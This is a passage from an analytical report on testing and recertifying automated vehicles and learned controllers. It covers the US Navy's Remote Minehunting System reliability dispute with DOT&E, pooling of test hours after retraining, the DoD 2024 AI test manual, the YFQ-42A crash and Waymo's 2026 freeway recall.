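Some errors in the weights matter much more than others. Moving one percentage point of trips from open road to roadworks adds about 0.0005 to the total, while moving it to rain adds only 0.000009. The company should therefore focus on counting roadworks. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) applies a more detailed version of this analysis to accidents at junctions. Some inputs had only minor effects, while others needed careful estimates. The researchers expect that carmakers could obtain some of these estimates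 from sensors in vehicles already on the road.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) evaluates a car over the whole range of scenarios without weighting them by likelihood. The paper argues that, for comparing highly automated cars, this gives approximately the same result as the weighted method. The unweighted method may help a buyer choose between two vans, but it can't show whether either meets a limit on failures per trip, because the unweighted average of the three failure probabilities in the table is 0.017, or 25 times the van's actual rate.

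When the profile changes, testers can keep the failure probability for each scenario and apply new weights. This is an advantage over a single mileage figure, but it works only if conditions within each scenario stay the same. They might not if, for example, roadworks in a new city mostly take place at night. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and gives the old and new settings separate, unknown failure probabilities. It combines failure-free scenarios from both settings with a limited prior belief about each.

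A controller's own behavior also affects how often it faces each scenario, and therefore how much weight that scenario should get. Liu and colleagues point out that a car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will face sudden lane changes more often. If testers take the frequency of lane changes from human driving, they may underestimate this car's failure rate, even if they measure its reactions perfectly.

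### When the simulator and controller share an error

Zhao and colleagues propose Risk Estimation Fidelity, a measure of how well a simulator reproduces real failure rates. A simulator passes if its estimate is within a chosen tolerance of the real one, with a chosen level of confidence. More tests reduce the part of any difference that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from the simulator's own bias.

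In one worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25%. To pass, the simulator's rate must be within two percentage points of the real rate, with 95% confidence. It fails because the calculated confidence is only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it and its rate rises to 2.9%. A run of 50,000 simulations then gives a rate of 2.83%. Widening the margin of error by the two-point tolerance gives a range of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate, at 90% confidence.

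The 500 real scenarios alone give a range of about 2.1% to 4.7% at the same confidence, so in this example the 50,000 simulations haven't narrowed the range. A tighter tolerance would help, but establishing it would take more real tests. For the delivery van, a tolerance of two percentage points would be about 29 times the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more and that their calculation breaks down when failures are very rare.

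The simulated total can also be close to the real one even when the simulator misses many failures. Suppose developers trained the van's controller in a simulator where traffic cones are always clean and upright. The controller handles those cones well but handles dirty or fallen ones less reliably, so it fails on 1% of simulated trips through roadworks and 5% of real ones. The simulated total is 0.00028 and the real total is 0.00068, so the simulator misses more than half of the failures even though the totals differ by only 0.0004.

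Zhao and colleagues want their measure to treat the two kinds of simulator error differently, because a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, but a hazard missing from the simulator could be catastrophic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a similar distinction in the records of safety monitors, which can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. If the records don't distinguish these two failures, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic.

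Dong and colleagues defend simulation if its fidelity is justifiable, it covers enough scenarios, and testers validate it with some real tests. Testers can use the weighted total to decide where to run those tests. In 200 real trips through roadworks, the van would fail about ten times, while the simulator predicts two failures. A gap that large would almost never happen by chance. If testers drew 200 trips at random, only about two would pass through roadworks, and the simulator's error would probably go unnoticed. On a test track, they would need cones and signs from real sites, because new ones would repeat the simulator's mistake.

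## Recertification after a breach: the Remote Minehunting System

Trials in real water can mislead testers as badly as a simulator if they leave out the conditions that cause failures. In 2013 the U.S. Navy reported that its uncrewed minehunting craft, the Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, averaged 213.7 hours between mission failures, nearly three times the required 75. Two years later, DOT&E estimated 22.7 hours. The Navy and DOT&E both documented their reasoning in detail because the programme had crossed a legal cost limit in 2009 and needed formal permission to continue.

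### How a cost breach leads to a reliability condition

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when the unit cost of a major weapons programme grows past set limits. It covers both procurement unit cost, which is the cost of buying the equipment divided by the number of units bought, and program acquisition unit cost, which also includes development. The U.S. Code section *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars* defines a "significant" breach as inflation-adjusted growth of at least 15% over the current baseline or 30% over the original one, and a "critical" breach as growth of at least 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original.

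After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense has to terminate the programme unless the Secretary certifies to Congress, within 60 days of the due date for the programme's cost report, that:

- the programme is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would provide an acceptable capability;
- the Pentagon's director of cost assessment has found the new cost estimates reasonable;
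- the programme has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its management structure is adequate to control its costs.

Reliability isn't on this list, but it can still become a condition. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary also has to identify the root causes of the cost growth and restructure the programme to address them. The programme normally loses its most recent milestone approval and can't sign new contracts until it gets a new one. If poor reliability contributed to the cost growth, the restructured programme has to improve reliability, and officials can check the improvement before they restore the approval. The law doesn't set a reliability figure, so officials have to choose one. They can choose a less demanding figure than before, because the law requires the Secretary to estimate the cost of finishing the programme with reasonable changes to its requirements.

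The Pentagon had 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, half of them critical, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). In January 2024, the Sentinel nuclear missile programme had a critical breach and lost its approval for full development. The Air Force was still restructuring the programme two years later, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). Congress's auditors saw the delay as a chance to correct earlier mistakes, including deficiencies in the performance requirements.

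### Why the minehunting programme breached

In December 2009 the Navy told Congress that the minehunting system's acquisition cost per unit had risen by 85%, from $12.1 million to $22.4 million in 2006 dollars. Procurement cost per unit had risen by 51%. Bailey, Gallo and colleagues (2010), in *Remote Minehunting System*, a study by the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon, divided the increase in acquisition cost among its causes:

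| Cause | Added cost per unit | Growth over baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fewer vehicles, built more slowly | $5.17 million | 43% |
| Reliability problems | $2.71 million | 22% |
| Error in the original cost estimate | $1.68 million | 14% |
| Other | $0.74 million | 6% |
| Total | $10.3 million | 85% |

The Navy had halved its order after choosing a different system for hunting submarines. Spreading the original $418 million development budget over 54 units instead of 108 added $3.87 million to the cost of each. Most of the reliability cost came from a $120 million programme to make the vehicle fail less often, which added $2.22 million per unit. The rest came from a five-year halt in production while engineers did the work.

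Reliability problems alone would have caused only a significant breach. The other causes would still have raised the unit cost by about 63%, enough for a critical breach. The cost limit therefore gave a late and indirect warning about the vehicle's reliability, which had been poor since its tests in 2005.

The Pentagon's root-cause office (PARCA, 2010) cited slightly different increases, 80% and 55%, from the Navy's regular cost report. Bailey and colleagues explain that this report had to match the President's budget, which didn't fully fund the reliability work.

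The Navy said the breach wasn't a sign of technical trouble. In January 2010 Geoff Fein of the trade publication Defense Daily reported that Captain Mike Good, who managed the equipment packages for the ships that would carry the vehicle, said the system had comfortably met eight of its nine key performance parameters and that reliability was the one area that "needs some work". The Navy was largely right about the cause of the cost growth. But a minehunter that keeps breaking down partway through a search is of limited use, even if it meets its other requirements.

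### What the early tests had shown

Until 2010 the formal requirement was an MTBOMF of 150 hours, with the system available 80% of the time. Bailey and colleagues list the results of seven tests:

| Test | MTBOMF (hours) | Availability |
|---|---:|---:|
| April 2005 | 22 | 58% |
| August 2006 | 76 | 97% |
| September 2006 | 46 | 90% |
| February 2007 | 58 | 93% |
| June 2008 | 42 | 72% |
| July 2008 | 92 | 46% |
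| September 2008 | 12 | 61% |

None of the tests reached 150 hours. The results ranged from 92 hours in July 2008 to 12 hours that September, and they can vary this much when each test has few failures and conditions differ. The Navy suspended the system's main operational test in June 2007. It then cancelled a second attempt, planned for September 2008, because it judged the system's reliability insufficient, according to DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)*. The 12-hour result came from the smaller assessment that replaced the cancelled test.

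To see whether fixes were helping, Bailey and colleagues put the results since 2005 on a Duane plot. They estimated a growth slope of 0.23, with 90% confidence bounds of 0.18 and 0.32, mostly below NIST's usual range of 0.3 to 0.6. Doubling the average time between failures takes about 20 times as many test hours at a slope of 0.23, compared with four times as many at 0.5. Reliability grew even more slowly after the first two points.

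The plot combines tests run in different conditions, so the slope doesn't measure only what the engineers achieved. Bailey and colleagues expected some in the Navy to dispute the method. They replied that after five years the system still hadn't reached a minimally acceptable level of reliability, which is true whatever the slope.

They also asked when the Navy could have known. For this they used a sequential test, which has no fixed length and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Testers choose an unacceptable MTBOMF and a good one, here 60 and 150 hours. After r failures in T hours, they calculate how many times more probable the result is for the unacceptable vehicle than for the good one:

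2.5^r × exp(−T/100)

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 150/60, or 2.5, and each hour of running lowers it slightly. With a 10% risk of error on each side, the basic version of the test rejects the vehicle when the ratio rises above 9 and accepts it when the ratio falls below 1/9. Three failures in the first 50 hours would be enough to reject the vehicle, and about 220 hours without one would be enough to accept it.

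The Navy could have used this method to reject the design after the April 2005 test. Bailey and colleagues chose the 60 and 150 hours for illustration, but found that any reasonable pair would have led to rejection or, at best, more testing. The Navy instead bought three vehicles in July 2005, four in September 2006 and one in April 2008, for $103.7 million in total. Bailey and colleagues blame poor government oversight. For example, the programme office approved the contractor's complete technical package in 2007 after individually signing fewer than 10% of the drawings.

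### The 2010 certification

The Pentagon's acquisition chief certified the restructured programme on 1 June 2010. The decision rescinded the programme's 2005 production approval and set out a path to a new review in mid-2014, according to the Department of Defense's *RMS December 31, 2010 SAR* (2010). It also required a reliability growth programme to raise the vehicle's MTBOMF to at least 75 hours. A later budget document, *Remote Minehunting Systems*, states that the cost estimate approved for the certification included this work.

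The new requirement was 75 hours, half the old one. The Navy argued that the 150-hour figure was outdated because it didn't account for the vehicle's role on the Littoral Combat Ship, the small warship that would carry it. If the failure rate is constant, the change lowers the required chance of completing a 24-hour mission from 85% to 73%. That may have been a sensible trade-off, but it also made the condition for keeping the programme easier to meet.

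The Navy and DOT&E already disagreed about the original vehicle's reliability. The Navy estimated it at 44.4 hours, while DOT&E estimated it at 21.8, using developmental and operational tests completed before June 2010. The difference affected whether the plan could work. If engineers addressed the causes of 95% of failures with fixes of average effectiveness, the growth potential would be about 133 hours from the Navy's starting point, well above the requirement, but only 65 from DOT&E's.

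### Why the Navy and DOT&E got different figures

The Navy planned three rounds of improvements (versions 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3). According to the Navy's account in the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2014), version 4.2 had accumulated 855 hours of "total system operating time" by June 2013, with a mean time between operational mission failures (MTBOMF) of 213.7 hours, which implies four mission failures. The programme office concluded that version 4.3 was unnecessary and spent the savings on fitting the system to the ship.

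The Navy had a good case on those numbers. Four failures in 855 hours give a 90% lower confidence bound of about 107 hours, well above the required 75. The dispute was over which hours and failures should count.

DOT&E objected to the growth programme's definition of reliability in four ways:

- It counted the time operators spent analysing sonar recordings after a mission, when the vehicle wasn't running.
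- It didn't require the vehicle to operate under a realistic load.
- It allowed extra maintenance if the crew finished within two hours.
- It left out several critical failures that an operational test would have counted as mission failures.

The requirement was for the vehicle, which can't fail at sea while it is on deck, so the analysis time shouldn't count toward the vehicle's figure. It could arguably count in a figure for the whole system, since a minehunting mission isn't over until someone has read the sonar data. DOT&E concluded that these rules had inflated the contractor's results by at least a factor of two.

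The published hours are consistent with this. DOT&E counted 438 hours of testing in the water in early 2013, about half the Navy's 855. If both figures describe the same trials, and the Navy's count of four failures was correct, the MTBOMF would be about 110 hours. That is still above the requirement, but the 90% lower bound would drop to about 55 hours. Excluding the time out of the water would therefore make a convincing demonstration inconclusive, even with no additional failures.

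The contractor's trials were also easier because the contractor ran the vehicle from shore in benign conditions, where the ship's launch and recovery equipment never stressed it. In tests aboard ship, the vehicle had rolled and swung so violently in the wake that it damaged both itself and the equipment.

A second round of testing, in late 2013, gives the clearest comparison because the Navy and DOT&E assessed the same events. Navy sailors ran two vehicles from shore on 18 missions. The Navy counted 385 hours and two mission failures, for an MTBOMF of 192.5 hours. DOT&E calculated 31.3 hours, even though it counted only failures that the ship's crew could not fully fix without outside help. DOT&E said the Navy had again included analysis time in its hours and had missed several critical failures that stopped missions.

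DOT&E's published assessment doesn't give the hours and failures it counted for this test. Its MTBOMF of 31.3 would require about 12 failures over all 385 hours, or about six over half of them. A difference in hours alone could explain the sixfold gap only if DOT&E accepted just 63 hours or so for 18 missions, so much of the disagreement was probably about how many failures to count.

The Navy was also relying on a simple average. Its own count of two failures in 385 hours gives a 90% lower bound of about 72 hours, so this test fell just short of demonstrating 75 hours at that confidence level. The Navy still judged that version 4.2 had met the reliability condition set in the 2010 certification.

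The disagreement continued through three versions of the vehicle:

| Vehicle and tests | Navy's MTBOMF (hours) | DOT&E's MTBOMF (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 4.0, to 2010 | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| Version 4.2, to June 2013 | 213.7 | Inflated by at least a factor of two |
| Version 4.2, late 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 |
| Version 6.0, 2014–15 | 39 (partial data) | 22.7 |

In its fiscal year 2014 report, DOT&E called the Navy's analysis "fundamentally flawed" because it overstated operating time and undercounted failures. DOT&E had also refused to approve an operational assessment of version 4.2 because the Navy intended to field a different version. The programme office agreed that the assessment would add little because it already had data from 89 missions.

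### Version 6.0 at sea

Version 6.0 had changes to make it compatible with the ship. DOT&E published the hours, failures and 80% confidence intervals for its tests, so readers can check the results:

| Test period | Hours | Vehicle failures | Vehicle MTBOMF (80% interval) | System MTBOMF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sept.–Oct. 2014, from ship | 139.0 | 3 | 46.3 (20.8–126.1) | 23.2 |
| Jan.–March 2015, from shore | 163.4 | 7 | 23.3 (13.9–42.0) | 20.4 |
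| April–Aug. 2015, from ship | 265.7 | 15 | 17.7 (12.5–25.8) | 15.6 |
| All | 568.1 | 25 | 22.7 (17.4–30.1) | 18.3 |

The first test is too short to show whether the system met the 75-hour requirement, since its interval includes that figure. DOT&E originally estimated 34.6 hours for what appears to be the same test. Counting three failures instead of four would explain the later increase, which favoured the Navy.

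The combined result is much stronger. A vehicle with an MTBOMF of 75 hours should have about eight failures in 568 hours, and the chance of 25 or more is less than one in a million if failures are independent. The upper end of the 80% interval is only 30.1 hours. A committee would have to excuse most of the 25 failures to bring the average up to the requirement.

In an August 2015 memo obtained by Defense News' *official minehunting system shows no improvement* (2015), test director Michael Gilmore wrote that recent testing provided "no statistical evidence" of improved reliability. That is a fair reading, because the interval for version 6.0 includes DOT&E's 21.8 hours for version 4.0. But the interval is also consistent with a modest gain since 2010, such as a true MTBOMF of 30 hours, which would be almost 40% better than 21.8.

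Gilmore went further and said the data indicated that reliability had "plateaued nearly a decade ago". This is harder to prove with so much variation between tests, but the April 2005 test gave 22 hours, almost the same as the result ten years later. The Navy's own figures also suggest a plateau, since they fell from 44.4 hours for version 4.0 to 39 hours for version 6.0.

In the 2015 trials, the ship launched vehicles 24 times but recovered them aboard only 18 times. Test support craft had to tow them to port the other six times. The ship averaged five hours of minehunting a week with four vehicles, less than a tenth of the pace the Navy had planned. Over six months of preparation and testing, shore staff spent more than 4,000 hours on maintenance to support about 108 hours of minehunting.

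The Navy's standard equipment package had two vehicles so that one could take over if the other failed, but six times during the trials neither vehicle aboard could hunt mines. On average, the ship spent 3.5 days at sea before it lost all of the system's minehunting capability, needed outside help with repairs, or had to return to port.

### The case for the vehicle

By 2015 the Navy accepted that the vehicles failed too often but maintained that the system could still do its job. USNI News reported in September 2015 that Navy engineers planned more thorough inspections before use, more spares and technicians, and better training, tools and procedures. These are reasonable remedies for a complicated vehicle with a small crew, and DOT&E recommended several of them.

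Lockheed Martin, which built the vehicle, offered a broader defence in a February 2016 statement to USNI News. The company pointed out that the 2015 trials were the first to use the vehicle as part of the ship's full minehunting package. Joint Navy and company teams had largely attributed the reliability problems to fitting the package together, the vehicles' configuration and poor maintenance. The vehicles were also about ten years old.

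The test record supports some of this. Six of the system's 31 mission failures in 2014 and 2015 were not attributed to the vehicle. Lost communications with the ship led to some of the worst incidents, including damage that took months to repair. A fair judgement of the company's design would separate these problems from faults in the vehicle, though the navy loses the mission in either case.

The shore test in early 2015 seriously weakens the company's explanation. The vehicle operated without the ship, from Lockheed Martin's own site in Florida, and still had seven mission failures in 163 hours. The upper end of that test's interval is 42 hours, so problems with the ship can't explain the whole shortfall. Old parts and poor maintenance might still have contributed.

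Lockheed Martin also said the package had exceeded its search-rate goals, despite only five hours of minehunting a week. The way the Navy wrote the requirement may explain this. In 2014 DOT&E complained that the search-rate requirement left out planning, travel to the search area and recovery from failures. A vehicle could therefore search quickly whenever it was working and still cover very little sea in a month. DOT&E warned that the system could meet all its main requirements and still fail to support the ship's mission.

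### Cancellation

In August 2015 Senators John McCain and Jack Reed, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to the Navy and the Pentagon about the memo and urged them to review alternatives. The Navy commissioned an independent review, and in February 2016 it stopped buying new vehicles. The Pentagon cancelled the programme the following month. According to Defense Daily, a senior official blamed the vehicle's poor reliability, not the sonar, and said the decision would save $750 million.

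The programme technically ended with another Nunn-McCurdy breach, because the Navy now had to divide its cost among ten vehicles. The 2014 acquisition report shows about $683 million in funding through that fiscal year, or $68 million per vehicle, against a baseline of about $27 million. The same report had shown no breach, because the 2010 certification had set a new baseline about twice the original and the unit cost was within 2% of it. A programme can therefore show no cost breach while missing the reliability condition imposed after its previous one.

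The milestone rule was more useful. Because the programme had lost its production approval, the Navy couldn't simply resume buying vehicles, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief twice postponed the review that might have allowed it. These delays left time for the ship trials. If officials had accepted the 2013 result and approved production at once, the Navy might have owned many more vehicles by the time it learned how often they failed at sea.

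The Navy eventually accepted part of the criticism. According to DOT&E, it concluded in early 2016 that relying on shore-based test measures had given "a false sense" of the vehicle's maturity and led to its being sent to sea too early. DOT&E itself called the Navy's claims of reliability growth "demonstrably incorrect". Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, thought that quicker prototyping would have exposed the problem sooner and led to a different vehicle.

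### A different decision in 2022

The Navy considered, among other replacements, an uncrewed boat based on the Unmanned Influence Sweep System, the minesweeper whose sound generator had failed unnoticed in 2019. The Navy declared the sweep system operational in July 2022. DOT&E had sent its classified test report the month before. DOT&E found the system unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability, according to the report's public summary.

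DOT&E reported that the system was available 29% of the time when it operated from a Littoral Combat Ship, well below the Navy's minimum. The public summary doesn't give the mean time between operational mission failures (MTBOMF), so outsiders can't tell how much of the downtime came from frequent failures and how much from slow repairs.

The Navy had a practical reason to proceed, because its existing minesweepers were ageing and, once they retired, the new system would be its only way of sweeping mines at sea. A commander might well prefer an unreliable sweeper to none. But the case for proceeding is weaker if commanders' plans require the system to be available more often than it can be.

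Rear Admiral Casey Moton, who ran the Navy's uncrewed-vessel programmes, later called the DOT&E report a "fair look" at tests from May and June 2021, according to Defense Daily, but said engineers had since dealt with the problems. The Navy had written a plan to correct each problem and changed the test vehicles before it declared the system operational. Moton said a further test in August 2022 showed "a marked improvement", with no significant repeats of the earlier problems, and that the new boats would have the fixes from the start of production.

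This claim is better than a projection because the Navy had tested the fixes on a ship. However, Moton gave no hours or failure counts, and DOT&E was still analysing the August test when it published its summary. The test also took place a month after the declaration, so it couldn't have informed that decision.

The Nunn-McCurdy process would not have changed this outcome, because it applies only to the Pentagon's largest programmes and the sweep system was in a smaller category. Declaring a system operational is also separate from approving full production, which the Navy expected to consider in 2023. Still, no breach had forced the programme to regain an approval, and the Navy could declare the system operational on its own assessment.

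### Lessons for a learned controller

Neither system is known to have had a learned controller. The Pentagon described the minehunting vehicle as semi-autonomous, and operators aboard ship directed it. The sweep boat followed pre-planned tracks while a remote operator watched for obstacles. The minehunting vehicle's recorded problems were mostly in hydraulics, latches, cables, pumps and communications, so its history provides little evidence about how often learned software fails or how well retraining fixes it.

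The counting problems apply more directly to learned controllers. Hours when the software is switched on but a person is steering would correspond to analysis time. Restarts or remote operators' corrections that scorers don't count as failures would correspond to permitted two-hour repairs. A quiet test range could correspond to the Florida shore. Any of these could raise the MTBOMF without improving the controller's decisions.

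The most useful precaution would be to write the recertification condition in the same terms as the operational test. The minehunting programme had to reach 75 hours under one definition but was tested at sea under another, so the Navy could say it had met the condition while DOT&E said the vehicle had failed. Officials could require the same failure criteria, the same kind of operating hours and a stated confidence level in both. They would also need to name the version to be tested, because the Navy declared success with version 4.2 but tested version 6.0 at sea.

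## Approving a learned controller again after a failure or an update

Officials who approve a specific version of a controller also have to decide what happens when engineers replace that version. A retrained controller is a new model, and nobody knows in advance how many of the old test results still apply to it.

### Pooling old and new hours

Suppose the survey boat's old controller ran for 500 hours with four mission failures. Engineers retrain it, and the new version runs for 100 hours with none. The requirement is still an MTBOMF of 75 hours at 90% confidence. If the engineers combine the two records, they have four failures in 600 hours. The chi-square formula for a demonstration test then gives a lower confidence bound just over 75 hours, so the boat passes. If they count only the new version's 100 hours, the bound is 43 hours and the boat fails.

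Pooling assumes that both versions have the same failure rate, which is hard to justify when engineers retrained the controller to change that rate. If the new version is better, pooling gives a cautious estimate, but if it's worse, pooling makes it look more reliable than it is. A new version that just misses the requirement has a 26% chance of running for 100 hours without a failure, so a navy that pools would accept it 26% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

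A compromise is to count each old hour and each old failure as a fraction of a new one. At half weight, the old record becomes 250 hours with two failures:

| Weight on old record | Total hours | Total failures | Lower bound (hours) | Failure-free hours the new version needs | Chance of accepting a version that just misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 43 | 173 | 10% |
| 25% | 225 | 1 | 58 | 167 | 11% |
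| 50% | 350 | 2 | 66 | 149 | 14% |
| 75% | 475 | 3 | 71 | 126 | 19% |
| 100% | 600 | 4 | 75 | 100 | 26% |

The boat passes on 100 new hours only if the old record counts in full. The old record saves little testing, 73 hours at full weight and 24 at half weight, because the old version had never demonstrated the requirement either. It averaged 125 hours between failures, but the lower bound on that average was 63.

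Frequent retraining adds risk because each new version gives the programme another attempt at the test. If three successive versions all fall just short of the reliability requirement, the chance that at least one passes the standard 173-hour test is 27%. With 100-hour tests and the original record counted at full weight, the chance is 60%.

### What could justify a discount

The navy should choose the weight before it sees the new results. Otherwise, the programme office can use the table to find the weight that gives the result it needs. The navy also needs some evidence that the versions behave alike to support its choice.

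The best evidence comes from knowing what didn't change. Retraining doesn't change the engine, so the old hours still count in full for engine failures. Suppose two of the four old failures were mechanical, which is two in 600 hours, or one per 300. If that rate is about right, the controller can have at most one failure per 100 hours if the whole boat is to have no more than one per 75. To show this, the new version must run for 230 hours without a controller failure. Separating the causes makes the test longer here, but it keeps testers from counting a good engine record as evidence for untested software.

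Regression tests are weaker evidence than they might seem. Suppose the old and new controllers behave equivalently in all of 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from the operational profile. At 95% confidence, they could still differ in up to 0.3% of scenarios. If the boat meets ten scenarios an hour, they could differ about once every 33 hours. Most differences might be harmless, but if half of them ended missions, the boat would miss its requirement.

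A navy could also look at its own past updates. If ten earlier retrainings each changed the failure rate by less than a fifth, it could reasonably give the old record substantial weight. To check this, the navy would need a log that ties every operating hour and failure to a software version, which California's takeover reports, for example, don't provide. The number of parameters changed is a poor substitute for this history, because nobody can read a controller's behaviour from its parameters.

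Programme offices may prefer to keep all the old hours and exclude the failures that retraining was meant to fix. Suppose two of the four old failures involved ferries. Excluding them leaves two failures in 600 hours and raises the lower bound to 113 hours. But the old version averaged one ferry failure per 250 hours, so even if retraining had changed nothing, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no ferry failures in the 100 new hours.

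Testing the repair directly would settle this much faster. If the old version failed in one ferry encounter in 20, the navy could send the new one past ferries 45 times. A controller that hadn't improved would have only about a 10% chance of completing all 45 without failing. Passing this test could satisfy the Army's rule that a test must demonstrate a fix before scorers remove a failure, but it wouldn't show whether retraining had damaged anything else.

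### The Pentagon's 2024 manual

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on testing AI extends operational testing beyond fielding. Each programme manager must document the criteria that will trigger new tests once the system is in service. The test strategy must also name the measures that testers will recheck as sensors, data feeds and threats change, and include a plan for detecting changes in the design or the environment.

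The department lets each programme decide what triggers new tests. A navy could require them after any retraining, after two similar failures within 100 hours, or whenever the boat spends more than 20% of its time in harbours. It could also set triggers so loose that new tests are never required.

When developers retrain a model, the test plan has to identify the regression tests and other checks the new version needs. Testers must track data and model versions, and relate any change in performance to earlier tests. The Department of Defense also wants them to use all relevant data as fully as possible, including contractors' results, but it gives no rule for weighting old results against new ones. Two programmes with the survey boat's record could give the old results weights of 0% and 100%, reach opposite verdicts, and each explain how its verdict relates to earlier testing.

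A controller can also change without retraining. Developers sometimes compress or convert a trained model to run on a different computer, and the department tells testers to consider the effects of doing so. A boat that gets a cheaper processor may need regression tests even if its training data stayed the same.

The test cases that operational testers hide from developers must include conditions unlike those in training. Keeping these cases secret gets harder after a failed test, because engineers need to know what went wrong. Suppose a new version fails 30 of 1,000 hidden cases and the testers hand over those 30. If engineers train on them, the next version may pass all 30 without improving on similar cases. The department expects the hidden set to grow over time, which lets testers replace the cases they have disclosed.

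Testers also have to make it possible to detect data drift, a change in the inputs a model receives in use. Drift can reveal a problem before the failure count does. In the earlier example, raising the harbour share from 10% to 30% cut the boat's MTBOMF from 69 hours to 30. Over 60 hours, the navy would expect about two failures instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. But the position log would show an obvious change, from six hours in harbour to 18.

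If a deployed system starts to perform badly, the department wants operators to be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version is the only kind of update for which the old record can count in full, provided the hardware and conditions are the same. However, it also brings back the faults that led to the retraining. For the survey boat, it would restore a controller with a lower bound of 63 hours. If drift caused the problem, the earlier version may have no record in the new conditions.

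The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so none of this applies to them. Retraining controllers that use these methods still raises the same questions.

### Certifying one task at a time

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook is advisory. Its recommended methods include task-based certification, which approves a system only for certain tasks, and post-acceptance testing, which continues while the system is in service.

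A controller with a mixed record can still qualify for some tasks if each task is approved separately. Suppose the old controller spent 450 of its 500 hours in open water, with one failure, and 50 in harbours, with three failures. The lower bound is 116 hours for open water and 7.5 for harbours. The navy could approve the old version for open-water surveys, even though the lower bound for the combined record falls short of 75 hours.

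The navy has to define the tasks before the test. If analysts divide the test record into ten tasks afterward and accept a 10% risk of wrongly approving the boat on each, a boat that just misses the requirement in all ten will pass about one by luck.

A retrained model may behave differently in every task, so the old version's test record may not apply to it. If the new version's 100 clean hours include 90 in open water, its bound there is only 39 hours. The controller would then lose the approval it had already earned for open water, even though engineers retrained it to fix faults in harbours. They could instead keep the old version for open water, where its strong record still applies, and run the new one only in harbours. But the boat would then need a dependable way to switch between versions, and an error in its position near the harbour mouth could leave the wrong one steering.

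Testing after acceptance can supply the missing hours if the navy starts with restricted use and keeps scoring failures by the same rules. The navy also needs a rule for withdrawing approval. Suppose approval lapses after three mission failures in the new version's first 100 hours. A boat with an MTBOMF of 25 hours would lose its approval 76% of the time, and one with an MTBOMF of 150 hours would lose it only 3% of the time. A boat exactly at the requirement would lose it 15% of the time, which is tolerable if the penalty is more testing rather than cancellation.

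### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed U.S. Air Force fighters. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after take-off in California. The crash injured nobody, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and Defense One (2026) reported that flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash.

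The fault was probably not in learned software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the jet's autopilot handles the basics of flying. A separate "AI pilot", which Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing, chooses manoeuvres and directs the flight software. General Atomics' president attributed the fault to a new autopilot designed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. None of these accounts describes the autopilot as trained on data.

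Knowing the cause of a failure can reduce the flying needed to approve a repair. The company would need about 230 take-offs without a failure to show by flying alone, at 90% confidence, that fewer than one take-off in 100 goes wrong. But engineers who know that the autopilot miscalculates weight and balance can check that calculation by entering every permitted combination of fuel and weapons and comparing the results with measured values. If they understand the fault correctly, a few days of these checks provide better evidence than months of flying. A learned controller often has no single calculation that engineers can check in this way.

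General Atomics says that it reviewed the crash with the Air Force and that technical authorities endorsed the software changes after a stringent evaluation. Its announcement omits the number of simulated take-offs and ground tests in that evaluation, so outsiders can't judge the evidence.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response to the crash vindicated accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That is a fair argument for resuming tests of an uncrewed aircraft, but it would not justify skipping evidence at the next stage, when squadrons depend on the aircraft.

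Progress since then has been quick. On 1 December, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the jet had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target. One successful shot shows that the jet can fire the missile, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the jet will fail.

The new autopilot may also make earlier evidence about the AI pilot less useful. If the aircraft now responds differently to the same command, flights with the old autopilot are a less reliable guide to how the AI pilot and the new autopilot will perform together, even if nobody has retrained the AI pilot.

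### Waymo's return to the freeway

Waymo's cars had driven far more than the YFQ-42A had flown, but their repair was harder to verify. Waymo's amended recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the U.S. road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes 13 cars entering freeway construction zones that spring. Six drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

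Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall, which it carried out by updating the software in its own cars. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and enabled remote staff to help more. It began updating 3,871 cars on 16 June and began returning them to freeways on 25 June.

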